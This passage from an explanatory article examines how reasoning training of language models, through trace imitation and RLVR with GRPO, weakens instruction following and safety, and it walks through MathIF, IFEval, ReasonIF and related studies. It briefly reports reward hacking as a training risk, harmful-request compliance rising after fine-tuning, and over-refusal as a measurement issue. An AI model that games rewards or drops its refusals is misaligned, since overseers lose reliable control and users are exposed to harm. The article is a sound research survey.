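# Degraded instruction following and safety behaviour after reasoning training

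## From chat model to reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, its intermediate working, before it answers. Developers usually make one by training an existing model further on problems in mathematics, code and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that one such training run at the Chinese company DeepSeek raised a model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

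The same training can also make models worse in other ways. Several studies find that reasoning models break user constraints such as word limits more often than the models they came from, comply more often with harmful requests, and overthink, continuing to reason after it has stopped helping. Repairing the safety loss may undo some of the gain in reasoning accuracy, an effect researchers call the safety tax. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists overthinking and unsafe behaviour among the unintended effects of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of the controlled evidence concerns open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1.

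### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Olmo 3, a family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers released every intermediate version. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The midtraining text includes some instructions and reasoning traces, so even a "base" model of this kind has already been trained on a little of the kind of data used in later stages.

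A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Instruction tuning trains it to do both, first through supervised fine-tuning on example exchanges and then, usually, through preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the ordinary chat model, which follows requests and refuses harmful ones.

Reasoning training comes next, sometimes followed by a final stage for safety and helpfulness. For this stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, DeepSeek trained one model to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers, and another to score safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It then used both scores as rewards. It added the general instruction data and the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked reward hacking, where a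 model finds shortcuts to a high score.

Reasoning models are not always built from chat models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) states that all current reasoning models were developed from well-trained chat models, including DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek reports that R1 and its precursor, R1-Zero, both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version without instruction tuning. For Olmo 3, the order was partly reversed: *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model started from a checkpoint of the Think model.

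Showing that reasoning training made something worse requires a matched baseline, meaning the exact model from which the reasoning model was trained. R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 were both trained from the same base model, so a difference between them could come from either model's training.

### Trace imitation

There are two main routes to a reasoning model, and many developers use both in turn. The simpler one is trace imitation, also called distillation. A developer collects prompts, has a stronger model write out a chain of thought and an answer for each, and trains the weaker model to reproduce that text. The objective is

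$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $m$ for the number of examples. $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, and $y_i$ is the text to imitate, which includes both the chain of thought and the answer and is $|y_i|$ tokens long. $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of that text, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model ($\pi$ is for "policy", the usual term in reinforcement learning), and $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability it gives that token.

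Training therefore raises the probability of each token in the given text, conditional on the tokens before it. A filler word in the reasoning counts as much as a digit of the final answer. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct and no penalty for moving the model far from where it started. Mathematically, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with unusually long targets.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

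In the second route the model writes its own answers and a program marks them. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier project to build open chat models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and gives essentially this objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

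$D$ is the set of training prompts, $x$ a prompt from it, and $y$ an answer that the model samples. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The verifier $v(x,y)$ returns a fixed positive reward if the program confirms the answer and 0 otherwise; the reward was 10 in Tülu 3, and many later recipes use 1. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting point. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output distribution has moved from another's:

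$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the two models match and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the reward must increase to offset a given amount of divergence.

In the Tülu 3 experiments, weakening the penalty with a smaller $\beta$ let the model drift further, and more drift typically meant a lower average across the benchmarks. DeepSeek nonetheless reduced the coefficient from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to 0.001 for R1-Zero. For R1-Zero it also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty tied the model to a recent copy of itself instead of the original. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omit the penalty, the latter for simplicity and to save memory.

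### GRPO, with four answers

The objective gives the goal and leaves open how to update the parameters. The method behind R1 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network of about the same size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO drops that network and compares several answers to the same prompt with each other. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the "advantage" of answer $i$ is

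$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Take four sampled answers to one mathematics problem, two of them correct, and suppose that the user also asked for at most 50 words:

| Answer | Correct? | Length in words | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 40 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Yes | 400 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | No | 45 | 0 | −1 |
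| 4 | No | 380 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so a correct answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets −1. The update then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

in which $y_i$ is now the $i$-th sampled answer, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its $t$-th token divided by the probability that token had when the model wrote the answer. Raising $\rho$ pays for answers 1 and 2, and lowering it pays for answers 3 and 4. The clip function cuts off the incentive once a probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, which keeps one batch from changing the model too much. If all four answers were correct, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the group would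 teach nothing. That is one reason for using larger groups: 16 answers per question for R1-Zero, 64 in DeepSeekMath.

*FIPO* (2026) points out that every token of an answer receives the same advantage, whatever it contributed. So answer 2 gets +1 on all 400 of its words, including the 350 over the limit, and answer 3 gets −1 on all 45 of its words.

### What the objectives leave out

In the table, keeping to the word limit makes no difference to the reward, because long and short answers were right equally often. If long answers had been right more often, which is plausible on hard problems, training on the same reward would have pushed the model towards breaking the limit.

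Training on mathematics problems doesn't reward refusals either, because the problems contain no harmful requests to decline. If the model refused a mathematics question, the verifier would return 0. Trace imitation has the same gap, because its objective is a sum over the examples in the dataset. If no example shows a refusal or a kept word limit, no term in the sum supports either behaviour. But the same parameters produce both algebra and refusals, so an update made to improve algebra can also change when the model refuses.

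The KL penalty is also averaged over the training prompts, so it measures the model's drift on mathematics problems. It limits changes in how the model responds to harmful requests only to the extent that those changes occur together with drift on mathematics problems.

The older habits survive if nothing disturbs them, and experiments are needed to find out whether something does. The gap comes from the choice of prompts and verifiers, not from the underlying mathematics. In Tülu 3, about half of the roughly 30,000 RLVR prompts carried constraints that a program could check, while DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between designated tags.

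### How researchers measure the behaviours

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test of how well models follow user constraints. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions, drawn from 25 types that a short program can check, such as a word count, a required language, a forbidden word or an exact closing phrase. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where the model met every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions it met. In 2023, GPT-4's "strict" scores were 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level. "Loose" scoring checks the answer again after removing asterisks or the first or last line, so an answer with a polite opening sentence can pass, but so can one that exceeded its length limit.

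A high IFEval score can overstate how well a model follows instructions. The Tülu 3 team took its training constraints from IFEval's list of constraint types, so a gain on IFEval may not carry over to unfamiliar constraints. Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen 3 32B scores 86.5 on IFEval but 37.3 on IFBench, a later test in the same style. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) observes that most such benchmarks remain centred on English.

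No short program can decide whether an answer is harmful, so researchers use another language model as the judge. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. They gave GPT-4 the policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and had it rate harm from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Many later papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw an answer judged harmful, and they use this name even when the prompts are plain requests. Judges and thresholds differ between papers, so a before-and-after comparison within one study is more reliable than a comparison of rates from different studies. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on these measures,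 so careful studies also count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

Overthinking is the simplest failure to measure, by counting tokens, but the count means little without accuracy beside it. R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training while its accuracy rose, and both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so the extra length may well have been useful. DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that R1 still reasons excessively on some simpler questions.

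### Earlier signs of the problem

Researchers were worried that further training could weaken refusals before reasoning models existed. Besides deliberate attacks, Qi and colleagues tested harmless fine-tuning by training two chat models for a single pass on Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1%. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, produced smaller rises in both. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness, but they don't choose between these explanations. Alpaca contains no long reasoning traces, so the result shows that training a model to imitate example answers can weaken refusals in general, but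 leaves open how reasoning data compares.

Tülu 3 is a milder case under RLVR, though it is a chat model and not a long-reasoning one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, RLVR raised the IFEval score, which the training rewarded, from 81.1 to 82.4. The average over six safety tests, which it did not reward, fell from 87.2 to 85.5. At 70 billion parameters, the safety average fell from 89.0 to 88.3. These changes are small and come from single models trained with a KL penalty, but they are in the direction one would expect from the objective.

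The older term "alignment tax" refers to the opposite loss, the ability a model loses when its developers train it to be helpful and harmless. The "safety tax" is the same idea applied to reasoning models.

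## Missed user constraints

In the GRPO example, the reward did not depend on the word limit. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, measured how well fully trained reasoning models follow such constraints. IFEval consists of general requests, so a model trained heavily on mathematics could do badly on it simply because the subjects are unfamiliar. Fu and colleagues therefore built MathIF, which adds the constraints to mathematics problems.

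### The MathIF benchmark

MathIF has 420 prompts. They include 90 problems each from the datasets GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad, and all 60 problems from the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. A third of the prompts carry one constraint, a third carry two and a third carry three. The constraints come from a list of 15, and a Python program can check each of them:

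| Category | Constraints | What the user may ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | At least, around or at most a given number of words |
| Lexical | 4 | Certain keywords, a word repeated a set number of times, no forbidden words, a given language |
| Format | 7 | A set number of bullet points, sections or highlighted passages; all capitals; all lower case; a limit on fully capitalised words; no commas |
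| Affix | 3 | An exact closing phrase, quotation marks around the whole answer, or the request repeated first |

For a prompt with constraints $C_1,\dots,C_n$, let $\mathbb{I}(C_i)$ be 1 if the answer meets the $i$-th constraint and 0 if it does not. Hard accuracy and soft accuracy are

$$\mathrm{HAcc}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}(C_i),\qquad \mathrm{SAcc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}(C_i)$$

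Suppose a user asks for at most 100 words, no commas and the closing phrase "Any other questions?". The model writes 80 words without a comma but adds a sentence after the phrase. Hard accuracy is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and soft accuracy is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. The benchmark scores average these values over the 420 prompts. Fu and colleagues also recorded whether each solution was correct, regardless of the constraints.

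They tested 23 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached a hard accuracy of 50.71%, so even this model broke at least one constraint on about half of the prompts. A selection of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Correct, no constraints | Correct, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.05 | 61.43 | 68.10 | 58.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.71 | 67.06 | 71.43 | 64.29 |
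| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 | 62.82 | 72.62 | 70.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 | 36.62 | 52.86 | 31.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.43 | 61.07 | 71.19 | 54.05 |
| s1-32B | 20.95 | 41.78 | 62.86 | 60.95 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.47 | 35.52 | 65.48 | 67.62 |

Model size is a poor predictor of how well models from different families follow constraints, since the 70-billion-parameter model scored below Qwen3-4B. Problem difficulty matters more, as Qwen3-14B met every constraint on 71.11% of the GSM8K prompts but only 20.00% of the AIME prompts. Part of that gap may come from the output limit of 16,384 tokens, because an answer cut off at the limit cannot end with a required phrase.

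Hard accuracy generally falls as the number of constraints rises, as expected, because it is the product of the scores on the individual constraints. Soft accuracy doesn't always fall. For Qwen3-14B it was 63.57% with one constraint, 60.71% with two and 76.90% with three. Fu and colleagues suggest that additional constraints may help a model follow each one. Alternatively, the benchmark's 15 combinations of three constraints may happen to contain easier ones.

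They also argue that models tend to sacrifice either correctness or compliance for the other, because answers that are both correct and fully compliant are rarer than answers that are only one or the other. But they would be rarer even if correctness and compliance were unrelated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 36.43% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints on 22.14%. If these were independent, about 8% of its answers would be both correct and compliant, 28% would only be correct and 14% would only be compliant.

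### Before and after reasoning training

A low score on MathIF does not show that reasoning training lowered it. For that, Fu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. They used IFEval (prompt-level strict accuracy) and FollowBench, a general benchmark on which they had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers:

| Instruction-tuned model → reasoning model | IFEval | FollowBench |
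|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.38 → 78.74 | 61.82 → 49.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → s1-32B | 80.96 → 58.04 | 60.12 → 51.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct → OlympicCoder-32B | 80.03 → 57.11 | 59.14 → 46.70 |

The baselines are matched, and the IFEval drops of 12 to 23 points are far too large to be due to chance on 541 prompts. These drops are the strongest evidence here that reasoning training can damage instruction following. But all three reasoning models were trained to imitate reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning, so the table can't show the effect of RLVR.

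Fu and colleagues addressed that with training runs of their own. They took about 40,000 mathematics problems and had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen series, write solutions. They kept the 18,000 that were correct and had a chain of thought of at most 8,192 tokens. Then they trained four models in four ways: imitation of these solutions, imitation followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, and reinforcement learning with an extra reward of 0.1 for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF, with average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks in brackets:

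| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Imitation + RL | RL alone | RL + format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 (1.21) | 7.86 (4.20) | 7.86 (12.54) | 9.52 (14.58) | 10.95 (11.17) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 (13.59) | 7.86 (23.10) | 7.62 (32.82) | 10.48 (28.39) | 14.52 (24.80) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 (18.91) | 7.86 (14.39) | 7.14 (24.71) | 8.33 (24.88) | 7.62 (23.95) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 (20.68) | 8.09 (29.11) | 8.57 (40.65) | 7.85 (32.61) | 7.86 (32.66) |

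Hard accuracy fell in 15 of the 16 trained models, and Fu and colleagues call the drop slight but consistent. How much of it could be chance? If a model meets all constraints with probability $p$, its measured rate over 420 prompts has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{420}}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, $p$ is 0.1595 before training, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and 0.1048 after reinforcement learning alone, with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the two measurements are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.8^2+1.5^2}\approx 2.3$ points. The drop of 5.5 points is therefore about 2.3 standard errors, above the usual threshold of two. After imitation, $p$ is 0.0786, a drop of 3.6 standard errors, and adding reinforcement learning to imitation gives almost the same result.

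For the other three starting models, no drop is much larger than one standard error. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 10.00 to 9.52 after reinforcement learning alone, a loss of two prompts out of 420. Nearly all the changes are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but it is weaker evidence than 15 separate results because four trained models share each baseline. One lucky baseline run would make all four look worse. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from a single run per setting.

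A more basic limitation is that the experiment started from base models that already followed few constraints, so their scores had little room to fall. Most of the trained models scored between 7% and 9%, which may be close to what answers would score by accident, for example by happening to meet a minimum word count. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much instruction-following ability RLVR would remove from an instruction-tuned model. The format reward seems to have helped Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 14.52% after training with it and 10.48% without it, but this difference is below two standard errors and came with a smaller gain in mathematics. A general comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning needs other experiments.

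### The distance hypothesis

Fu and colleagues propose that long reasoning itself is part of why models miss user constraints. The user states a constraint in the prompt, and the model then writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer that must satisfy it. With more text in between, the model may give the constraint less weight.

Their first evidence is a correlation. When they sorted the answers of three models into six groups by length of reasoning, compliance fell as length rose. But models tend to reason longer on harder problems, where they also comply less.

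A better test varies the length of the reasoning and keeps the problems the same. The researchers did this with budget forcing, which adds the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop reasoning, so that it continues. When they applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the GSM8K prompts, soft accuracy fell steadily as they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight. This matches the hypothesis, but the result comes from one small model and 90 prompts, and the model would not have written the extra reasoning without being forced to continue.

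They also varied the cap on response length during reinforcement learning, again starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A response over the cap was cut off and earned no reward for its answer, so tighter caps pushed the model towards shorter reasoning.

| Training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| Cap of 1k tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
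| Cap of 2k tokens | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| Cap of 4k tokens | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| Cap of 8k tokens | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

Fu and colleagues describe this as a consistent decline in compliance as responses get longer. Soft accuracy falls at each step, but hard accuracy is slightly higher at 4k than at 2k, and mathematics scores stop improving after 4k. Hard accuracy falls 4.76 points from 1k to 8k, or about 1.9 standard errors, so the trend is plausible but not firmly established. The tightest cap gave the best compliance but lowered the mathematics score by more than 7 points.

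The largest effect came from adding "Wait" and repeating the constraint after the model had finished reasoning, right before the answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while its correctness fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, hard accuracy rose from 17.14% to 21.66% and correctness fell from 31.67% to 22.38%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained less than one point of soft accuracy and lost almost 22 points of correctness.

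The increase for Qwen3-32B is more than four standard errors, so the model could satisfy many of the constraints it had been breaking. However, repeating a constraint not only shortens the distance but also reminds the model of the constraint and signals that it matters. A fair test of distance would place other text of the same length at that point, or repeat the constraint early in the reasoning.

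### Reasoning with the same weights

A reasoning model has different weights from its instruction-tuned baseline, and it also writes a chain of thought before answering. The drops of 12 to 23 points on IFEval combine the effects of both differences. To isolate the effect of the chain of thought, one can run the same model with and without it.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, did this with 15 models, mostly ordinary chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with larger ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. In one condition the model answered directly. In the other, the prompt told it to think step by step about the constraints first. The tests were IFEval and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions in which some constraints depend on others. The scores are percentages of constraints met:

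| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, with reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |

Li and colleagues report that scores fell on IFEval for 13 of 14 models and on ComplexBench for all 14. Reasoning training cannot have caused these losses, because the models' weights did not change. Li and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1 and found a small drop on IFEval, from 85.2 for V3 to 83.3 for R1, but they acknowledge that the two models differ in more than reasoning.

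A review of more than 1,500 cases found that reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one.

Li and colleagues state that they scored the answer, but one of their examples contradicts this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to write a haiku in Italian without commas, and its haiku had none. The constraint was still marked as broken because, according to the accompanying analysis, there were commas in the thinking text. If this happened often, some of the measured loss is an artefact of scoring the thinking text.

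*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoids the problem by removing the reasoning before scoring. The study uses Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, which have a built-in switch that turns thinking on or off without changing the weights or the wording of the request. Turning thinking on lowered prompt-level accuracy on IFEval by 0.55 to 3.52 points in these models. In four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family, it left accuracy unchanged or raised it by up to 3.33 points.

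Behind these averages, between 10% and 20% of the prompts switched between pass and fail in Qwen3, in both directions. For Qwen3-1.7B, which had the largest drop, about 109 of the 541 prompts switched, and new failures outnumbered new passes by 19. If each switch had been equally likely to go either way, the standard error of that difference would be $\sqrt{109}\approx 10.4$, so even the largest drop is a little under two standard errors. However, scores dropped at all five sizes.

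Senthil Kumar found a clearer pattern by type of constraint. Across the Qwen3 models, thinking improved results by 5.3 points on "planning" constraints, which require counting or coordination across the whole answer. It worsened them by 8.5 points on "precision" constraints, where one stray comma or word is enough to fail. The pattern also held in all four Hunyuan models, which matters because the groups were based on the Qwen3 results. With the same groups applied unchanged, the Hunyuan models gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning and lost 5.3 to 9.6 points on precision.

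Much of the precision loss is associated with longer answers, which give more chances for mistakes. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to between 1.6 and 2.3 points. This comparison excludes the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it shows that length matters but not exactly how much of the loss it explains.

In these results, thinking at inference lowers the scores of Qwen3 models by a few points at most, while s1-32B and OlympicCoder-32B scored about 23 points below their baselines. This suggests that most of the drop in those two models came from their training. The evidence is indirect, because Qwen3 was designed to answer with or without thinking and the other two were not. A direct test would make a model such as s1-32B answer without reasoning and compare it with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

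### Constraint attention

Li and colleagues looked inside the models for a cause. When a language model generates a token, each of its layers distributes "attention" over the earlier tokens, as a set of weights that add up to 1. Let $a_j^{(l,t)}$ be the weight that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ at step $t$, averaged over the parallel attention heads of the layer. GPT-4o marked the parts of each prompt that state a constraint, and $C$ is the set of those tokens. Constraint attention is the average weight on them:

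$$\alpha^{(l,t)}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}a_j^{(l,t)}$$

Averaging over the positions $\mathcal{A}$ of the answer tokens gives one number per layer, and subtracting the value with reasoning from the value without it gives the attention drop:

$$\bar\beta^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{A}}\alpha^{(l,t)},\qquad \Delta\beta=\bar\beta_{\text{direct}}-\bar\beta_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The drop was positive in most cases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the average drop was larger where reasoning had worsened compliance than where it had improved compliance, especially in the early and middle layers.

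A positive drop can occur even if the model treats the constraint exactly like every other token, because reasoning adds tokens that share the attention. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly, each token gets 1/100 = 0.01. After 400 tokens of reasoning, each gets 1/500 = 0.002, so constraint attention has fallen by 0.008. The comparison between better and worse cases is more informative because both contain reasoning, but it is still a correlation in very small models. Nobody raised the attention artificially to see whether compliance recovered.

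Other measurements fit poorly with the idea that models lose track of the constraint as the text grows. Li and colleagues correlated reasoning length with the change in compliance that reasoning produced. For the 13 models they list, the correlation coefficients on IFEval range from −0.18 to 0.15, showing almost no relationship. The two most negative are for the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, the only dedicated reasoning models in the list, so distance from the constraint may still matter a little in models that reason at length. On ComplexBench, even those two models have coefficients close to zero.

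Senthil Kumar scored how closely the most relevant passage of the reasoning matched the constraint. For planning constraints, this score was almost uncorrelated with success (about 0.02). Relevance was highest in cases that passed without thinking but failed with it. The models had often written about the rule and then broken it, which Senthil Kumar calls an execution gap. The relevance scores come from a model made for web search, so they measure whether the topic came up, not how good the reasoning about it was.

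### Four remedies without retraining

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover the loss without retraining the main model:

- **Worked examples.** They put three or four corrected examples in the prompt. This helped some models and badly hurt others: Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 59.0 to 36.8 on IFEval.
- **Self-reflection.** The model checked its own answer and revised it if necessary, at the cost of a second run. On IFEval this improved 11 of 14 models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which rose from 57.7 to 74.3. On ComplexBench it made 10 of 14 worse.
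- **Letting the model choose.** The model first decided whether a request needed reasoning. It caught most of the cases where reasoning helped but also chose reasoning in many cases where it didn't.
- **A separate classifier.** For each model, they trained another model on half of the prompts to predict whether reasoning would help, and tested it on the other half. This gave the most consistent gains.

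All these gains are relative to answering with reasoning. The classifier raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 59.0 to 69.7 on IFEval, but the same model had scored 75.2 without reasoning. For 10 of the 13 models listed, using the classifier scored lower than answering directly. (The comparison is approximate, because the classifier was tested on only half of the prompts.) For requests like those in IFEval, switching reasoning off would usually have used less compute and scored higher. It doesn't solve the problem for requests that combine a hard problem with a strict format, and repairing the model itself requires further training.

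### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users can also set rules for the chain of thought, for instance to keep it short or to read it in their own language. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six types of instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end the reasoning with an exact disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals, and use no commas. The study added these to 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, and tested six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters.

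The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, followed the instruction in about a quarter of its reasoning traces. The average was 15.6%, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the main response. Compliance varied widely by type of instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but none of the six models ever produced reasoning in JSON or in capitals.

Kwon and colleagues set the word limit at the 20th percentile of the lengths a model produced without any instruction. A model that ignored the limit would therefore still meet it about 20% of the time, so a score of 20% on this type means no control. In the final benchmark they used the limits for GPT-OSS-120B, which usually reasons most briefly, so the limits were harder for the other models to meet.

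Compliance was lower on harder datasets, with an average correlation of 0.784 between accuracy and compliance. The correlation stayed positive for every model when the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning, another sign that length isn't the whole explanation, though each model's correlation is based on only five datasets. When the researchers told a model that it had broken the instruction and let it try again, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average but stayed below 45% for every model.

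Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning traces rewritten to obey such instructions. With 238 examples, compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27 and accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73, which could be chance on 300 questions. Training on a further 715 examples raised compliance to 0.44 but lowered accuracy to 0.68, a drop less likely to be chance. They attribute the lower accuracy to overfitting, since the training examples came from a different kind of material.

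ReasonIF has no matched baselines and couldn't easily have them, because an instruction-tuned model has no separate reasoning section to control. Its results concern a skill that developers apparently never trained, rather than one that models lost. Kwon and colleagues suggest that RLVR places little emphasis on the content of the reasoning, which is consistent with this.

Training a model to follow instructions in its reasoning can make it worse at following them in its final answer. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen3 and Phi-4 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to follow instructions in their reasoning, so that they would stop copying users' private data into it. They scored the reasoning and the final answer separately on IFEval, counting individual instructions with loose scoring. For the Qwen3-8B version that did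 best on the reasoning, the reasoning score rose from 39.33 to 76.26, while the final-answer score fell from 86.99 to 47.48.

Puerto and colleagues avoided the conflict by training two small sets of add-on weights, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, and swapping them when the reasoning ended. Qwen3-8B then scored 76.26 on the reasoning and 86.15 on the answer. On MathIF, excluding its GSM8K problems, the same method raised the model's final-answer score from 59.89 to 76.41. The method sometimes lowered performance on the task itself.

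### When constraints impair the task

Following the constraints may also make a model worse at the problem. In MathIF, most models solved fewer problems when constraints were present, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy fell from 52.86% to 31.67%. But some constraints, such as writing a proof-like solution in a foreign language, obviously make the task harder.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, removed that difficulty. They let a model $M$ solve a set of tasks and kept the set $X_{\text{succ}}$ of those it solved. From each successful solution they derived five constraints that the solution already met, concerning its method, length, style, keywords and structure. If the solution had four paragraphs, for example, a constraint might ask for four paragraphs. Then they gave the model the same task $x$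 again with these constraints $C$ attached. The measure, SustainScore, is the share of tasks it still solved:

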